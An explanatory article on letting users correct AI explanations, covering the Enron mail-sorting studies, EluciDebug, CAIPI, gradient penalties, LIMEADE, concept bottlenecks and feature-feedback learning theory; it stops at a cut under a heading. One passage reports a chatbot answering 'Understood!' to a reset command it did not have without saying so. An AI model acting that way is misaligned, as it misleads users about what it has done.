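# Letting users correct an AI system's explanations: feedback through concepts, rules and stated preferences

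## What does it mean to correct an AI system's explanation?

Many AI systems give a reason along with an answer. For example, a lender's model might list the figures that counted against an applicant, or an image classifier might shade the part of a photo it relied on. Usually people can only read these reasons, but some systems also let people change them by striking out a bad one, correcting a concept, rewriting a rule or stating a preference. The system then uses the change to revise its answer or how it reaches later answers. This work dates back to at least 2007 and belongs to interactive machine learning, the branch of AI research in which people shape a model by using it.

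A mail filter is a convenient example because real ones already do part of this. Google (2012) announced that Gmail would show a brief explanation at the top of every spam message. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, the AI assistant Copilot in Outlook ranks incoming mail, shows a few lines on why a message seems important, and accepts written criteria from the user.

A filter could go further than either of these. For example, a buyer for a repair shop might get a message from a supplier saying that an offer on brake pads ends today, asking for a reply and attaching a price list. The filter puts the message in the junk folder and shows its reasons. It highlights the words "offer" and "today", reports "time pressure: yes", and gives a rule that if a message asks for a reply and has an attachment, it is junk.

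### Five things to correct

Suppose a junk mail filter wrongly flags a price quote that a user wanted. The easiest thing for her to correct is the label. Clicking "not junk" gives the filter the right answer for that message but doesn't show it where its reasoning went wrong. She could instead correct the reason by removing the word "offer", since half her legitimate mail contains it. She could change the concept "time pressure" from yes to no, because a price with an expiry date is not a scammer's threat. She could edit the rule by adding "unless I have written to this sender before". Or she could state a preference in ordinary words, such as that she would rather delete ten junk messages than miss one quote.

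The last of these doesn't fix an error in quite the same sense. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports an experiment that separated feedback on a text classifier's decisions from feedback on its highlighted words, which participants changed by clicking. Its background discussion distinguishes tasks with one right answer, where feedback repairs mistakes, from tasks without one, where feedback pulls the system towards the user's own view. Sorting junk mail involves a bit of both, because a phishing message is junk for everybody but a newsletter is junk only for people who are tired of it.

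### What the filter is showing her

An *explanation* is anything a system shows a person as the reason for its output, whether or not that reason actually produced the output. The highlighted words are a *feature attribution*, a kind of explanation that scores how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column) contributed to the output.

For a simple filter the scores can be exact. Naive Bayes, an old method for sorting text, in effect gives each word $j$ a weight $w_{jk}$ for each folder $k$ and adds up the weights of the words present:

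$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_j w_{jk}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, and the message goes to the folder with the highest score. With two folders, only the difference between the scores matters. If "offer" adds 1.4 towards junk, "today" adds 0.9, the attachment adds 0.6 and "brake" subtracts 1.9, the total is 1.0 and the message goes to junk. Without "offer", the total is −0.4 and the message goes to the inbox.

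However, an attribution can leave it unclear which property of the input the model used. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a highlighted red sports car, where the highlight doesn't show whether the model reacted to a car, a sports car or the colour red. A highlighted "today" is ambiguous in the same way. A *concept* is more definite because it is a property people can name, such as time pressure, that a model detects and uses in its prediction. Some models, such as concept bottleneck models, compute the named concepts first and then compute the answer from them, so a person can change a concept's value and get a new answer.

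A *rule* is an if-then statement that applies to every message meeting its conditions. It becomes a *feedback rule* when a user writes or edits it and the system must take it into account.

But if the filter is a neural network with millions of parameters (numbers learned in training), it probably contains no rule about replies and attachments. The rule on the screen comes from a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that developers train to imitate a complex one. Developers can build one by running many messages through the network, recording its outputs, and training a small set of rules to reproduce them.

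An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model computes. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out that faithfulness and ease of understanding almost always conflict. A full trace of a large network's calculation would be accurate but useless to a reader, and any simplification loses some accuracy.

For language models that explain their own answers, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the idea into a test. A tester inserts text into the input, such as the phrase "price list" into an email, then records whether the verdict changes (influence, 1 or 0) and whether the new explanation cites the phrase (mention, 1 or 0). A faithful explanation mentions the phrase if and only if the phrase changed the verdict. The score is the correlation between influence and mention across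 a dataset.

### From a crossed-out word to a changed system

All these systems run some version of the same loop. The system makes a prediction and explains it, and the user corrects the explanation. The system then turns the correction into a change somewhere in its workings and shows the user the result.

Translating the buyer's correction is the hard step. She has crossed out a word without supplying a number or indicating how widely her objection applies. She may think "offer" means nothing in this message, in mail from this supplier, or in anyone's mail. The designers have to decide, and their decision determines which of three things the edit changes.

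A correction may change only the current output. The filter recalculates the one message without "offer", moves it to the inbox and keeps no record, so next week's offer lands in junk again. Corrections inside a chat work similarly unless someone has added a memory. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) explains that a chatbot can adopt a requested approach for the rest of the conversation, but its parameters don't change and the new approach is lost when the chat ends.

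The edit may instead be stored outside the model, which stays unchanged. The filter saves "ignore 'offer' for this user" in a list and checks the list whenever it runs. Outlook's written criteria seem to work this way, since Microsoft says it does not use customers' prompts, responses or data to train the foundation models behind Copilot. Memory software for AI agents also stores corrections outside the model. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that tries to separate corrections meant for the current task from lasting ones, and keeps the temporary ones out of long-term storage.

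The edit may instead change the model's learned parameters. The filter lowers its weight for the word "offer", or adds the corrected message to its training data and retrains. Every message containing the word now gets a different score, including many the buyer wasn't thinking of, and if other people share the model, their messages' scores change too. Such an edit is *global*, meaning it affects every case the model handles, while a *local* edit affects only one case or one user.

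### Why the user often can't tell which it was

In all three cases the buyer sees a message move from one folder to another. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, one click on Gmail's real spam button moves the message, may send later mail from the same sender to spam, and gives Google a copy that it may analyze to protect users in general. The user sees the first effect at once and may notice the second weeks later, but nothing on the screen shows what came of the third. In Outlook, by contrast, new criteria apply only to future mail, so a user who adds a criterion sees no change in the inbox.

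Chatbots add a further difficulty, because they can acknowledge an instruction without carrying it out. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined 11,429 Python-related conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no memory between sessions. In 450 of them, a user's request presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. One user explained that a laptop had died in the middle of an earlier conversation, and the chatbot asked whether they would like to continue it. In five conversations the user tried to reset the session, usually by typing "clear". One reply began "Understood!", and none of the five revealed that there was no such command.

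In the same logs, people seem to learn a system's limits mainly when it fails visibly. Judging by internet addresses, nobody who asked for an image in one conversation asked again in another, but 18% of those who asked the chatbot to read a web page, where it could make up a plausible summary, came back with another such request. The researchers also allow that users whose requests failed visibly may just have left. Memory doesn't remove the uncertainty, because assistants that have it keep some corrections and lose others. *MindMemOS* notes that corrections made in passing while an agent is working are easily lost when the session ends.

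### Correcting a reason that was never the real one

Suppose the network junked the brake-pad message because the supplier had switched to a new sending address, but the surrogate, which uses only words, gave "offer" as the reason. The buyer strikes out "offer". If the system edits the surrogate, she gets a better-looking explanation, but the network behaves exactly as before. If the system retrains the network to ignore "offer", the network still reacts to the address. Her correction is sensible in both cases, but it doesn't address the cause.

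Teso and colleagues argue that an unfaithful explanation may show a bug that isn't in the model, and that asking people to fix such a bug deceives them and wastes their effort. They also accept that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable, because a complete explanation would overwhelm the user and a faithful one can take too long to compute.

There is also no general way to carry an edit from a surrogate back to the original model. Weld and Bansal think one is unlikely to be found, because simplifying a model discards information and generally can't be reversed, but they expect methods for particular types of model. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built one for decision trees in *Editable XAI*. Their system converts the user's edited tree into an equivalent neural network.

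The problem takes another form with language models, because their explanations are fluent text that reads like a first-hand account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it arrived at that answer. A user who corrects the explanation may therefore be correcting plausible text that doesn't describe what the model did.

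### The first studies

A version of this problem had already appeared in the study that started much of this work, *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007). The researchers wanted to know what people would tell a mail sorter if they could tell it anything. They took 122 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the collapsed energy company, and had two algorithms sort them into four folders. Naive Bayes got 60% right, and Ripper, which learns if-then rules, got 75%.

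Thirteen students without a computer science background then worked individually with pens and printouts. Each message came with a predicted folder and one of three explanations: a rule, a list of keywords, or the most similar message from the training data. The participants spent 15 minutes on each style of explanation, thinking aloud, crossing things out and writing in the margins.

They had plenty to offer. The researchers counted 331 criticisms and suggestions and sorted them by the change each would require.

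| Kind of advice | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 175 | 53% | File under Enron News if "changes" and "policy" appear |
| Change a word's weight | 39 | 12% | "Payroll" should rank above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 34 | 10% | Recognize a web address as such |
| Combine features | 17 | 5% | Treat a first and last name as a unit |
| Use relations between messages or people | 14 | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
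| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 52 | 16% | Drop the default rule |

The researchers estimated that the two algorithms could have used 27% of this feedback with little change. It consisted of changes to words, weights or combinations that required only a knowledge of English, which a program could get from a dictionary or a large body of text. Another 24% involved the same kinds of changes but relied on common sense, such as knowing which words belong to business talk, and that was harder to supply in 2007. The remaining half needed new research. For example, a program that sorts each message separately can't use the advice that replies belong with the original message.

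Some complaints were about flaws in the explanation rather than in the classifier. One participant objected that "points" was the only keyword behind a decision. The classifier had used all the words in the message, but the explanation showed only the top words that the message shared with a similar one. Stumpf and colleagues concluded that any system taking such feedback would need a way to distinguish a fault in the explanation from a fault in the model.

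The participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the sorter on 28% of messages, rightly on 22% and wrongly on 6%, so about one in five of their objections was mistaken. They were filing a stranger's mail and were counted as right when they agreed with its owner. People might well do better with their own mail.

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) were the first to feed the thirteen participants' keyword and similarity feedback to an algorithm, in two offline tests. They reduced the task to two folders, with 50 training messages, 11 messages with feedback and 371 for evaluation. For comparison, they trained a naive Bayes classifier on the participants' folder corrections without their reasons.

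The first test treated the advice as constraints. The sorter dropped any word a participant had rejected. Any word a participant had promoted had to have a positive weight and count for more than the ten most telling words the participant hadn't chosen. Following the feedback this literally lowered average accuracy by 5% with the keyword feedback and about 3% with the similarity feedback. Participants had often named words the sorter already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News, or too few words to make a difference. Some constraints also forced the other weights to poor values.

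In the second test, the researchers treated the user as a second classifier alongside the first, a method they named user co-training. They pooled the words each participant had marked for a folder, and the second classifier assigned each message to the folder with the most marked words in that message. The researchers then added the messages that the two classifiers had sorted most confidently to the training data and repeated the process. With keyword feedback, user co-training beat the comparison sorter for 11 of the 13 participants (p = 0.006), and it helped most where corrected folders alone had left accuracy below 50%. With similarity feedback, it did better in 7 of 12 cases, which could easily be chance.

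So the same people's advice lowered accuracy under one translation and raised it under another. Eleven messages of feedback from one mailbox is little evidence for preferring user co-training in general, and Stumpf and colleagues caution against doing so. In one of the two feedback styles, user co-training did noticeably worse for four of the participants than ignoring their reasons, and the researchers found no pattern that explained why.

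## How does correcting the reasons for a prediction change the model?

Since the Enron experiments, researchers have tried other ways of using a person's advice to change a model, and Teso and colleagues sort them partly by where the correction is applied. EluciDebug, a mail sorter, writes the correction directly into the model's parameters. CAIPI, which can train any kind of classifier, turns it into extra training examples. Another method adds it to the loss, the number that training is designed to minimize. LIMEADE accepts corrections to a surrogate model and must then transfer them to the original.

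In *explanatory interactive learning*, a person corrects a model's reasons as well as its answers during training. The corrections usually target a *spurious cue*, a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. For example, if most of last year's junk mail happened to mention Tuesday, a filter will treat "Tuesday" as evidence of junk. Checking the labels won't reveal the problem, because every label is right.

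### Setting the word weights by hand

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug to look like a mail program with folders. It uses a version of naive Bayes that counts how often each word occurs. The probability that message $d$ belongs in folder $c$ is proportional to

$$\Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n\mid c)^{f_{nd}}$$

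Here $\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the training messages and $f_{nd}$ is the number of times word $w_n$ occurs in the message. The program estimates each word's probability in each folder as

$$\Pr(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The other term, $p_{nc}$, in effect adds imaginary occurrences of the word. It is normally 1, which keeps a word that has never appeared in a folder from forcing the whole product to zero. EluciDebug lets the user change $p_{nc}$ by dragging a bar for the word up or down.

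Suppose "offer" occurs seven times in the junk folder and once in the inbox, and the two folders contain about the same number of words. Adding one imaginary occurrence to each count makes the ratio 8 to 2, so each "offer" makes junk four times as likely. (The logarithm of 4 is about 1.4, the weight "offer" had in the brake-pad example.) If the user drags the inbox bar up until it stands for seven imaginary occurrences, the ratio becomes 8 to 8 and the word no longer affects the prediction.

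That edit would weaken as more mail came in. With 70 real occurrences in junk and 10 in the inbox, the ratio would rise back above 4 despite her seven imaginary ones. EluciDebug therefore keeps the ratio of imaginary to real occurrences fixed, so her seven grow to 70.

Kulesza and colleagues made this adjustment because one of their design principles is that a system should always honour user feedback. They cite research on learning thermostats, in which a device that seemed to ignore its users discouraged them from giving more feedback. Their other principles for corrections say users should be able to act on the explanation itself, undo any change, and see the small effects of each edit. EluciDebug has an unlimited undo button, marks rising and falling confidence with arrows, and turns a message grey when its predicted folder has just changed.

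The principles are that explanations should be accurate and complete without overwhelming anyone. EluciDebug manages this by simplifying the sorter instead of the explanation. The sorter starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders, so EluciDebug can show all ten. In offline tests, going from 10 words to 50 didn't improve the sorter's accuracy.

In the study, 77 people with little or no programming experience each spent 30 minutes sorting messages about hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, where they could only move messages to the right folder.

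People with the full program added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of 18.3. They labelled 47 messages, against 182 for the group that could only label. Each of their actions raised the sorter's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses) by 0.0034, about twice the 0.0016 of the label-only group. Their final sorters scored 0.85, against 0.77 for the label-only group.

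That comparison limited both groups to a short word list, though, while ordinary text classifiers use most or all of the words available. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the sorters offline on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The retraining left out the word edits, so it isn't evidence that the edits did harm. It does suggest that the editing tools led people to label less. Three participants with the full program labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

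Kulesza and colleagues also report a 52% gain in understanding. After the task, participants predicted how a similar sorter would file 12 short messages and explained why. Graders marked only the reasons, and the full-program group averaged 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the other group. About three quarters of the gap came from words that happened to be in the training messages but had no obvious link to the topic. But only the full-program group could see a chart of the sorter's important words during the test, so part of the gain may come from reading the chart. Neither group really grasped that the sorter also favours the fuller folder, with averages of 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on those questions.

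### Teaching with altered copies

Because a neural network has no list of word weights for users to adjust, Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, designed CAIPI to correct a model by changing only its training data. This makes it usable with almost any classifier.

CAIPI builds on active learning, in which the program chooses the examples for a person to label, usually the ones the model is least sure about. For each example, CAIPI shows the model's answer and an explanation from LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to approximate the original model's behaviour around that example. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies the right one and can ignore the reasons. If the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts of the input that shouldn't have counted. For each marked part, CAIPI makes a fixed number of copies of the example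 with that part altered and the label unchanged. It then adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

For example, a spam filter might correctly label a fake parcel notice as junk but highlight "Tuesday" as a reason. The user marks "Tuesday" as irrelevant. The program then makes three copies of the notice, replacing "Tuesday" with "Friday" in one, "March" in another and "blue" in the third, and labels all three as junk.

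Suppose "Tuesday" appears in eight of ten junk messages and two of ten legitimate ones. If the user marks the word as irrelevant in all eight, the program adds 24 copies of those messages with the word removed. "Tuesday" then appears in 8 of 34 junk messages (24%) and 20% of legitimate ones, so it is nearly useless as evidence. But the copies also repeat the other words in those eight messages, which gives those words influence the user didn't ask for.

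Teso and Kersting tested the idea on photos of clothing, each with a small grey patch added in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the type of clothing in the training photos but was random in the test photos. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test photos correctly. The corrections were copies of the training photos with the patch randomized. Adding one copy of every photo raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%.

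The corrections for those patches came from a *simulated user*, a program that supplies corrections from the dataset's stored answers in place of a person. This one marked every patch and nothing else. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the altered copies less weight when real corrections are likely to be incomplete or wrong.

How well corrections work also depends on the model's design. In another simulated test, either of two rules could explain every label in a set of tiny coloured images, and the simulated user's corrections favoured one of them. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. A similar classifier without that restriction barely responded, because it could keep using both rules.

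The study's only participants were 17 students, who watched scripted training sessions and made no corrections themselves. The image classifier gave the same answers in every session. When the students saw no reasons for those answers, 35% believed the classifier had learned the correct rule. When highlighted pixels showed its reasons, that share rose to 65% if the highlights settled on the right places and fell to 12% if they didn't.

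### A penalty for wrong reasons

If a model is differentiable, meaning that calculus can tell how its output responds to tiny changes in the input, there is a more direct way to discourage a bad reason. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term for it to the loss:

$$L=-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

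The sum before $\lambda_1$ is the ordinary prediction error. For each example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if answer $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. The error is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

The middle term contains the user's corrections. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a user marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative next to it is an *input gradient*, which measures how much the model's log probabilities would shift if feature $d$ changed slightly. Squaring it makes shifts in either direction count. The last term, which is standard in training, keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ from growing too large.

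For a filter that adds up word weights and has two folders, the gradient is $w(1-2p)$, where $w$ is the word's weight and $p$ is the probability of junk. The brake-pad message had a total score of 1.0, which gives $p = 0.73$, and "offer" had a weight of 1.4. If the buyer marks "offer", this adds about $0.42\,\lambda_1$ to the loss. "Brake" has a larger weight but adds nothing, because she didn't mark it. Training reduces the penalty by shrinking the weight of "offer" until the loss in accuracy on other messages outweighs the gain.

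The formula also lets a model avoid the correction by being completely undecided, because the penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$ whatever the weight. Prediction error normally prevents this, but not if $\lambda_1$ is huge. Ross and colleagues found that their network did no better than guessing when they set $\lambda_1$ too high. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the most accurate on held-out data fails here, because those data generally contain the same spurious cue and a model that uses it scores better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the error and the penalty are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

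Their main test, on which the clothing test above was modelled, used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on test images where the patches were random. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits. The researchers made these marks themselves, which was easy because they had added the patches.

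Users may not need to mark every example. In the set of tiny coloured images with two possible rules, which Teso and Kersting later borrowed, switching the network from one rule to the other took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. When every batch of training data included some marked images, 50 were enough. The program applies a soft penalty to the marked features instead of deleting them, because people's marks are often imprecise and the model can then keep using a feature that turns out to matter.

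Ross and colleagues also tried the method without marks from people. The program trains a network, marks the features that network relied on most, trains another with a penalty for relying on them, and repeats. An expert can then choose among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, one repetition was enough to stop the networks from relying on the patches, although they began to do so again in the last round.

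### Advice that passes through a surrogate

Both CAIPI and LIMEADE rely on surrogates for their explanations, but LIMEADE also accepts advice that isn't about a mistake, so a user can ask for more of something as well as less. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) built LIMEADE into a public website that recommends computer science papers. The recommender represents each paper as a long list of numbers from a neural network, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. A linear surrogate imitates the recommender using ordinary words and two-word phrases, and explains each suggestion with four of these terms. Users can give each term a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

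LIMEADE turns the reader's advice into a new training example, rather than transferring the edit from the surrogate to the recommender. If a reader gives "agents" a thumbs up, the program finds the 100 papers in which that term is most prominent and averages the lists of numbers that represent them. It adds the result to the reader's history as one imaginary paper that she liked, and retrains the recommender.

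In its general form, the method makes several such examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the item the user was looking at. Lee and colleagues explain the weighting with the term "BERT", which is a language model in computer science and a gene in biology. A reader who wants more papers on the language model probably doesn't want papers on the gene.

Twenty-one people with experience of reading computer science papers used the site both with and without the term buttons. They had up to ten minutes with each version to build a feed on a topic of their choice. All 21 felt more in control with the buttons, and 17 trusted that version more. But when they rated the top 20 recommendations from each version without knowing which was which, the scores did not differ significantly, and the small difference favoured the version without the buttons. Participants had made about the same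 number of ratings in both versions, so for similar time and effort, commenting on reasons did not measurably improve the recommendations compared with rating more papers.

Lee and colleagues suspect that their choice of terms was partly to blame. Ten participants complained about the terms, often because they were too general or repeated each other. Some also ran out of things to correct, because the site showed the terms that mattered most in the surrogate, and after a few minutes users had already approved most of these. More varied terms would give users more to correct but would explain the recommendation less faithfully.

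The method did better in two simulations. One replayed the logs of 30 real feeds, in which users had rated papers and terms on their own initiative. Adding the term ratings slightly improved the ranking of papers, especially when the recommender had only two rated papers to learn from. Overall, the gains were statistically significant (p = 0.017), though in this simulation the term ratings were added to the paper ratings and didn't replace any.

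The other simulation trained 20 image classifiers, such as a giraffe detector, from one positive and one negative photo each. A program supplied the advice, using the dataset's outlines to mark the giraffe. Accuracy started at about 67% and rose by 9.3 percentage points with the advice, compared with 8.2 with an ordinary update from the same two extra photos. With ten starting examples, the advantage was no longer significant. Lee and colleagues think the classifiers may by then have found useful information in the backgrounds, which the advice discouraged them from using.

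### How well do the spurious cues disappear?

Planted patches are easier to correct for than cues in real photos. The researchers know exactly where the patch is, and because it is random in the test images, any model that stops using it gains accuracy. In real photos, a kitchen or a surfboard in the background may appear more often with one gender in both the training and the test sets, so a model that ignores it can lose accuracy.

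Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, tested CAIPI, the penalty and a combination of the two on photos of this kind. They trained a network to classify 1,830 photos of single people from a public collection, half labelled male and half female, and used heat maps to show which parts of a photo it relied on. To simulate user feedback, they took the collection's outline of each person and treated everything outside it as irrelevant. At each step the program corrected five photos, chosen either because the network was unsure about them or because it was right and more than 90% confident.

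Satriani and colleagues ran 22 variants. The table gives some of them, all measured with the same kind of heat map.

| Corrections | Photos chosen | Accuracy | Share of heat map on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 74% |
| One altered copy per photo | Unsure | 75.4% | 70% |
| Five altered copies per photo | Unsure | 71.2% | 82% |
| Five altered copies per photo | Confident | 66.1% | 58% |
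| Penalty | Unsure | 68.4% | 69% |
| Penalty | Confident | 71.1% | 67% |
| One altered copy and penalty | Confident | 73.3% | 51% |

In 19 of the 22 variants, the network relied less on the background than before, but the background's share never fell below 49%. The network relied on the background more in the other three, all of which made five copies of photos with uncertain predictions. Accuracy fell in 20 variants, by almost 12 points in the worst case. The largest gain was 0.8 points, or about two photos in a test set of 257.

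The best compromise combined one altered copy with the penalty, chose photos the model was confident about, and used a heat map built into the network. It cut the background share to 54% without changing accuracy. Photos the model was confident about generally worked better than uncertain ones, contrary to the usual advice in active learning. Correcting the reasons may well help most when the answer is already right, which is the only case where CAIPI requests a correction.

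Satriani and colleagues also see signs of greater fairness, because the errors became more evenly divided between women and men. Photos of women made up 53.8% of the misclassified photos without corrections and 52.0% with five copies of confident photos. But that variant made many more errors overall. Misclassified photos of women rose from about 14% of the test set to about 18%, and errors on photos of men increased too, so it's hard to call the change an improvement for anyone. The outlines also include clothing, so the corrections did nothing to stop the network from using it to classify people.

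The methods can remove a spurious cue almost completely when the cue is marked precisely and consistently, but only partly when the mark covers everything except the person. In both cases a program did the marking. Of the studies so far, only those of EluciDebug and LIMEADE had people correct reasons as they worked, and neither was designed to remove a known spurious cue.

### What correcting by features can guarantee

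For one carefully defined kind of feedback, learning theory can show how many corrections a teacher would need to give in the worst case, which experiments like these can't. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that explains each answer by pointing to a similar example it has already seen. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that distinguishes the new example from the earlier one.

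Their example is a program that sorts animals. It labels a seahorse a "mammal" and gives a horse as the similar example. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. This feature only has to separate the group the teacher has in mind for seahorses from the group she has in mind for horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, which it couldn't do because whales also live in water.

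Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into $m$ groups, unknown to the learner. All examples in a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some single feature is present in every example of one group and absent from every example of the other. They prove that under these conditions a simple learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, however many features there are to choose from.

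The learner keeps a list of rules, each made of features joined by "and". When no rule fits a new example, the learner gives a default answer. If the default is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature the teacher names. When a rule fits but gives the wrong answer, the learner adds the opposite of the named feature to that rule, so that the rule no longer covers examples like the new one.

The proof bounds the number of rules and the number of features in each. Each rule starts from one example and belongs to that example's group. Every feature in the rule comes from the teacher and holds for the whole group, so the rule covers its own group. A new rule can therefore come only from a group without one, which limits the number of rules to $m$. Each feature added to a rule excludes at least one entire group with a different label, so a rule has at most $m$ features. Since every mistake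 adds exactly one feature to some rule, there are at most $m^2$ mistakes.

If a person's mail falls into ten groups of this kind, the filter will make at most 100 mistakes, even with a million words to choose from. In a test on 101 animals with 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified them all correctly. The program picked the separating features at random, and a human teacher might well choose better ones.

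The guarantee can't get much better in general. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) prove that for any learner there are cases in which the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $m^2$.

### What a wrong explanation costs

All of this assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes. If the teacher names even one feature that doesn't hold for the whole group, the learner adds it to a rule, and from then on the rule excludes some of the examples it should cover. Dasgupta and Sabato allow for up to $k$ exceptions, which are examples where the teacher's label or feature doesn't fit the groups. These can be errors, but they can also be unusual cases, such as a penguin or a platypus, that don't fit the simple rules.

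If each exception gets its own group, the other groups have to be split so that a single feature still separates them from the new one. With $d$ features available, one group can turn into $d+1$ groups. Dasgupta and Sabato's learner instead adds a feature to a rule only after several examples support it, and deletes rules that collect too many features.

Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the waiting is unnecessary. It is enough to take the original learner and delete any rule that reaches $m$ features, since a sound rule never gets that long. At most $k$ rules can be unsound, because each exception can spoil or create only one. The learner therefore makes at most $m+k$ rules in all. A rule that survives accounts for at most $m-1$ mistakes and a deleted one for $m$, which gives a total of at most

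$$m(m-1)+mk$$

With ten groups and five exceptions, that comes to 140 mistakes. The 2020 bound allows 915 if all five exceptions could point to the same wrong feature.

Each exception can still cause up to $m$ mistakes, so the total grows if the teacher keeps making errors at a steady rate. At the students' 6% error rate in the first Enron study, with 17 or more groups, the formula's limit on mistakes is higher than the number of messages, so it guarantees nothing. Sabato has a better result for examples that arrive at random instead of in the worst possible order. Given enough examples, a different algorithm's rate of mistakes falls to the rate of exceptions, so if the teacher is wrong on 6% of messages, the filter would end up wrong on about 6% too.

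Real teachers may not think in tidy groups. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop that assumption and define a teacher as any combination of a labelling and a way of choosing features. They ask what limit on mistakes a learner can guarantee if it doesn't use randomness and knows only that its teacher belongs to a certain class. The lowest such limit is a number $d$ they call the DFF (discriminative feature feedback) dimension. Suppose an opponent chooses the examples and feedback, which must always be consistent with at least one teacher in the class. Then $d$ is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can be sure of making the learner wrong every time.

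In one example, each input is an endless string of zeros and ones, and the right answer is the digit at one secret position. If the learner sees only labels, an opponent can keep it making mistakes forever, because infinitely many positions always remain possible. With explanations, the learner makes at most one mistake, because the first feature the teacher names is the secret position.

A learner that receives corrected reasons is more sensitive to the teacher's errors than one that gets only labels. If the teacher can break the protocol in up to $k$ rounds, the learner can start afresh whenever it has made more than $d$ mistakes since its last start, because that proves there was an exception. This keeps the total to at most $(k+1)d+k$. Bar Oz and colleagues show that for some classes of teachers no learner can do much better, so each exception can add about $d$ mistakes. When a learner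 gets only labels, the number of mistakes is roughly $k$ plus a term that grows with $\sqrt{kd}+d$, so when there are many wrong labels, each adds little more than one mistake.

The difference comes from explanations that build on one another. In the worst case that Bar Oz and colleagues construct, each feature the teacher gives is one piece of a secret, and any $d-1$ pieces reveal nothing about it. All the pieces have to concern the same earlier example. If the teacher mislabelled that example, the pieces are worthless, and the learner can't find this out until it has made $d$ mistakes collecting them.

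Some kinds of teaching are less fragile. For teachers who do think in groups, $d$ is proportional to $m^2$, and Sabato's bound grows by only $m$ mistakes for each exception, far fewer than $d$ when there are many groups. Nobody has yet worked out which properties of the feedback determine how much harm a teacher's error does.

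## How does correcting a concept change a prediction?

CAIPI, the gradient penalty and LIMEADE all require retraining a model before a user's correction has any effect. A *concept bottleneck model* responds immediately, because it computes its answer from named concepts whose values a person can overwrite. Researchers had built such models before, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named them in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave a simple method for turning an ordinary neural network into one.

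The model consists of two functions:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The function $g$ takes the input $x$, such as a photo or an email, and predicts a value for each concept. Then $f$ predicts the answer from those values alone, so $\hat y=f(g(x))$. The concepts form a bottleneck because $f$ receives all its information about the input through them. In a *concept intervention*, a person replaces one of the predicted values, and $f$ recomputes the answer.

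Koh and colleagues built one version that grades arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Another version tells 200 species of bird apart using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. To build such a model, developers resize one layer of a network so that it has one unit per concept, then train each unit to predict its concept. The drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data as well as the answers.

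### One correction in numbers

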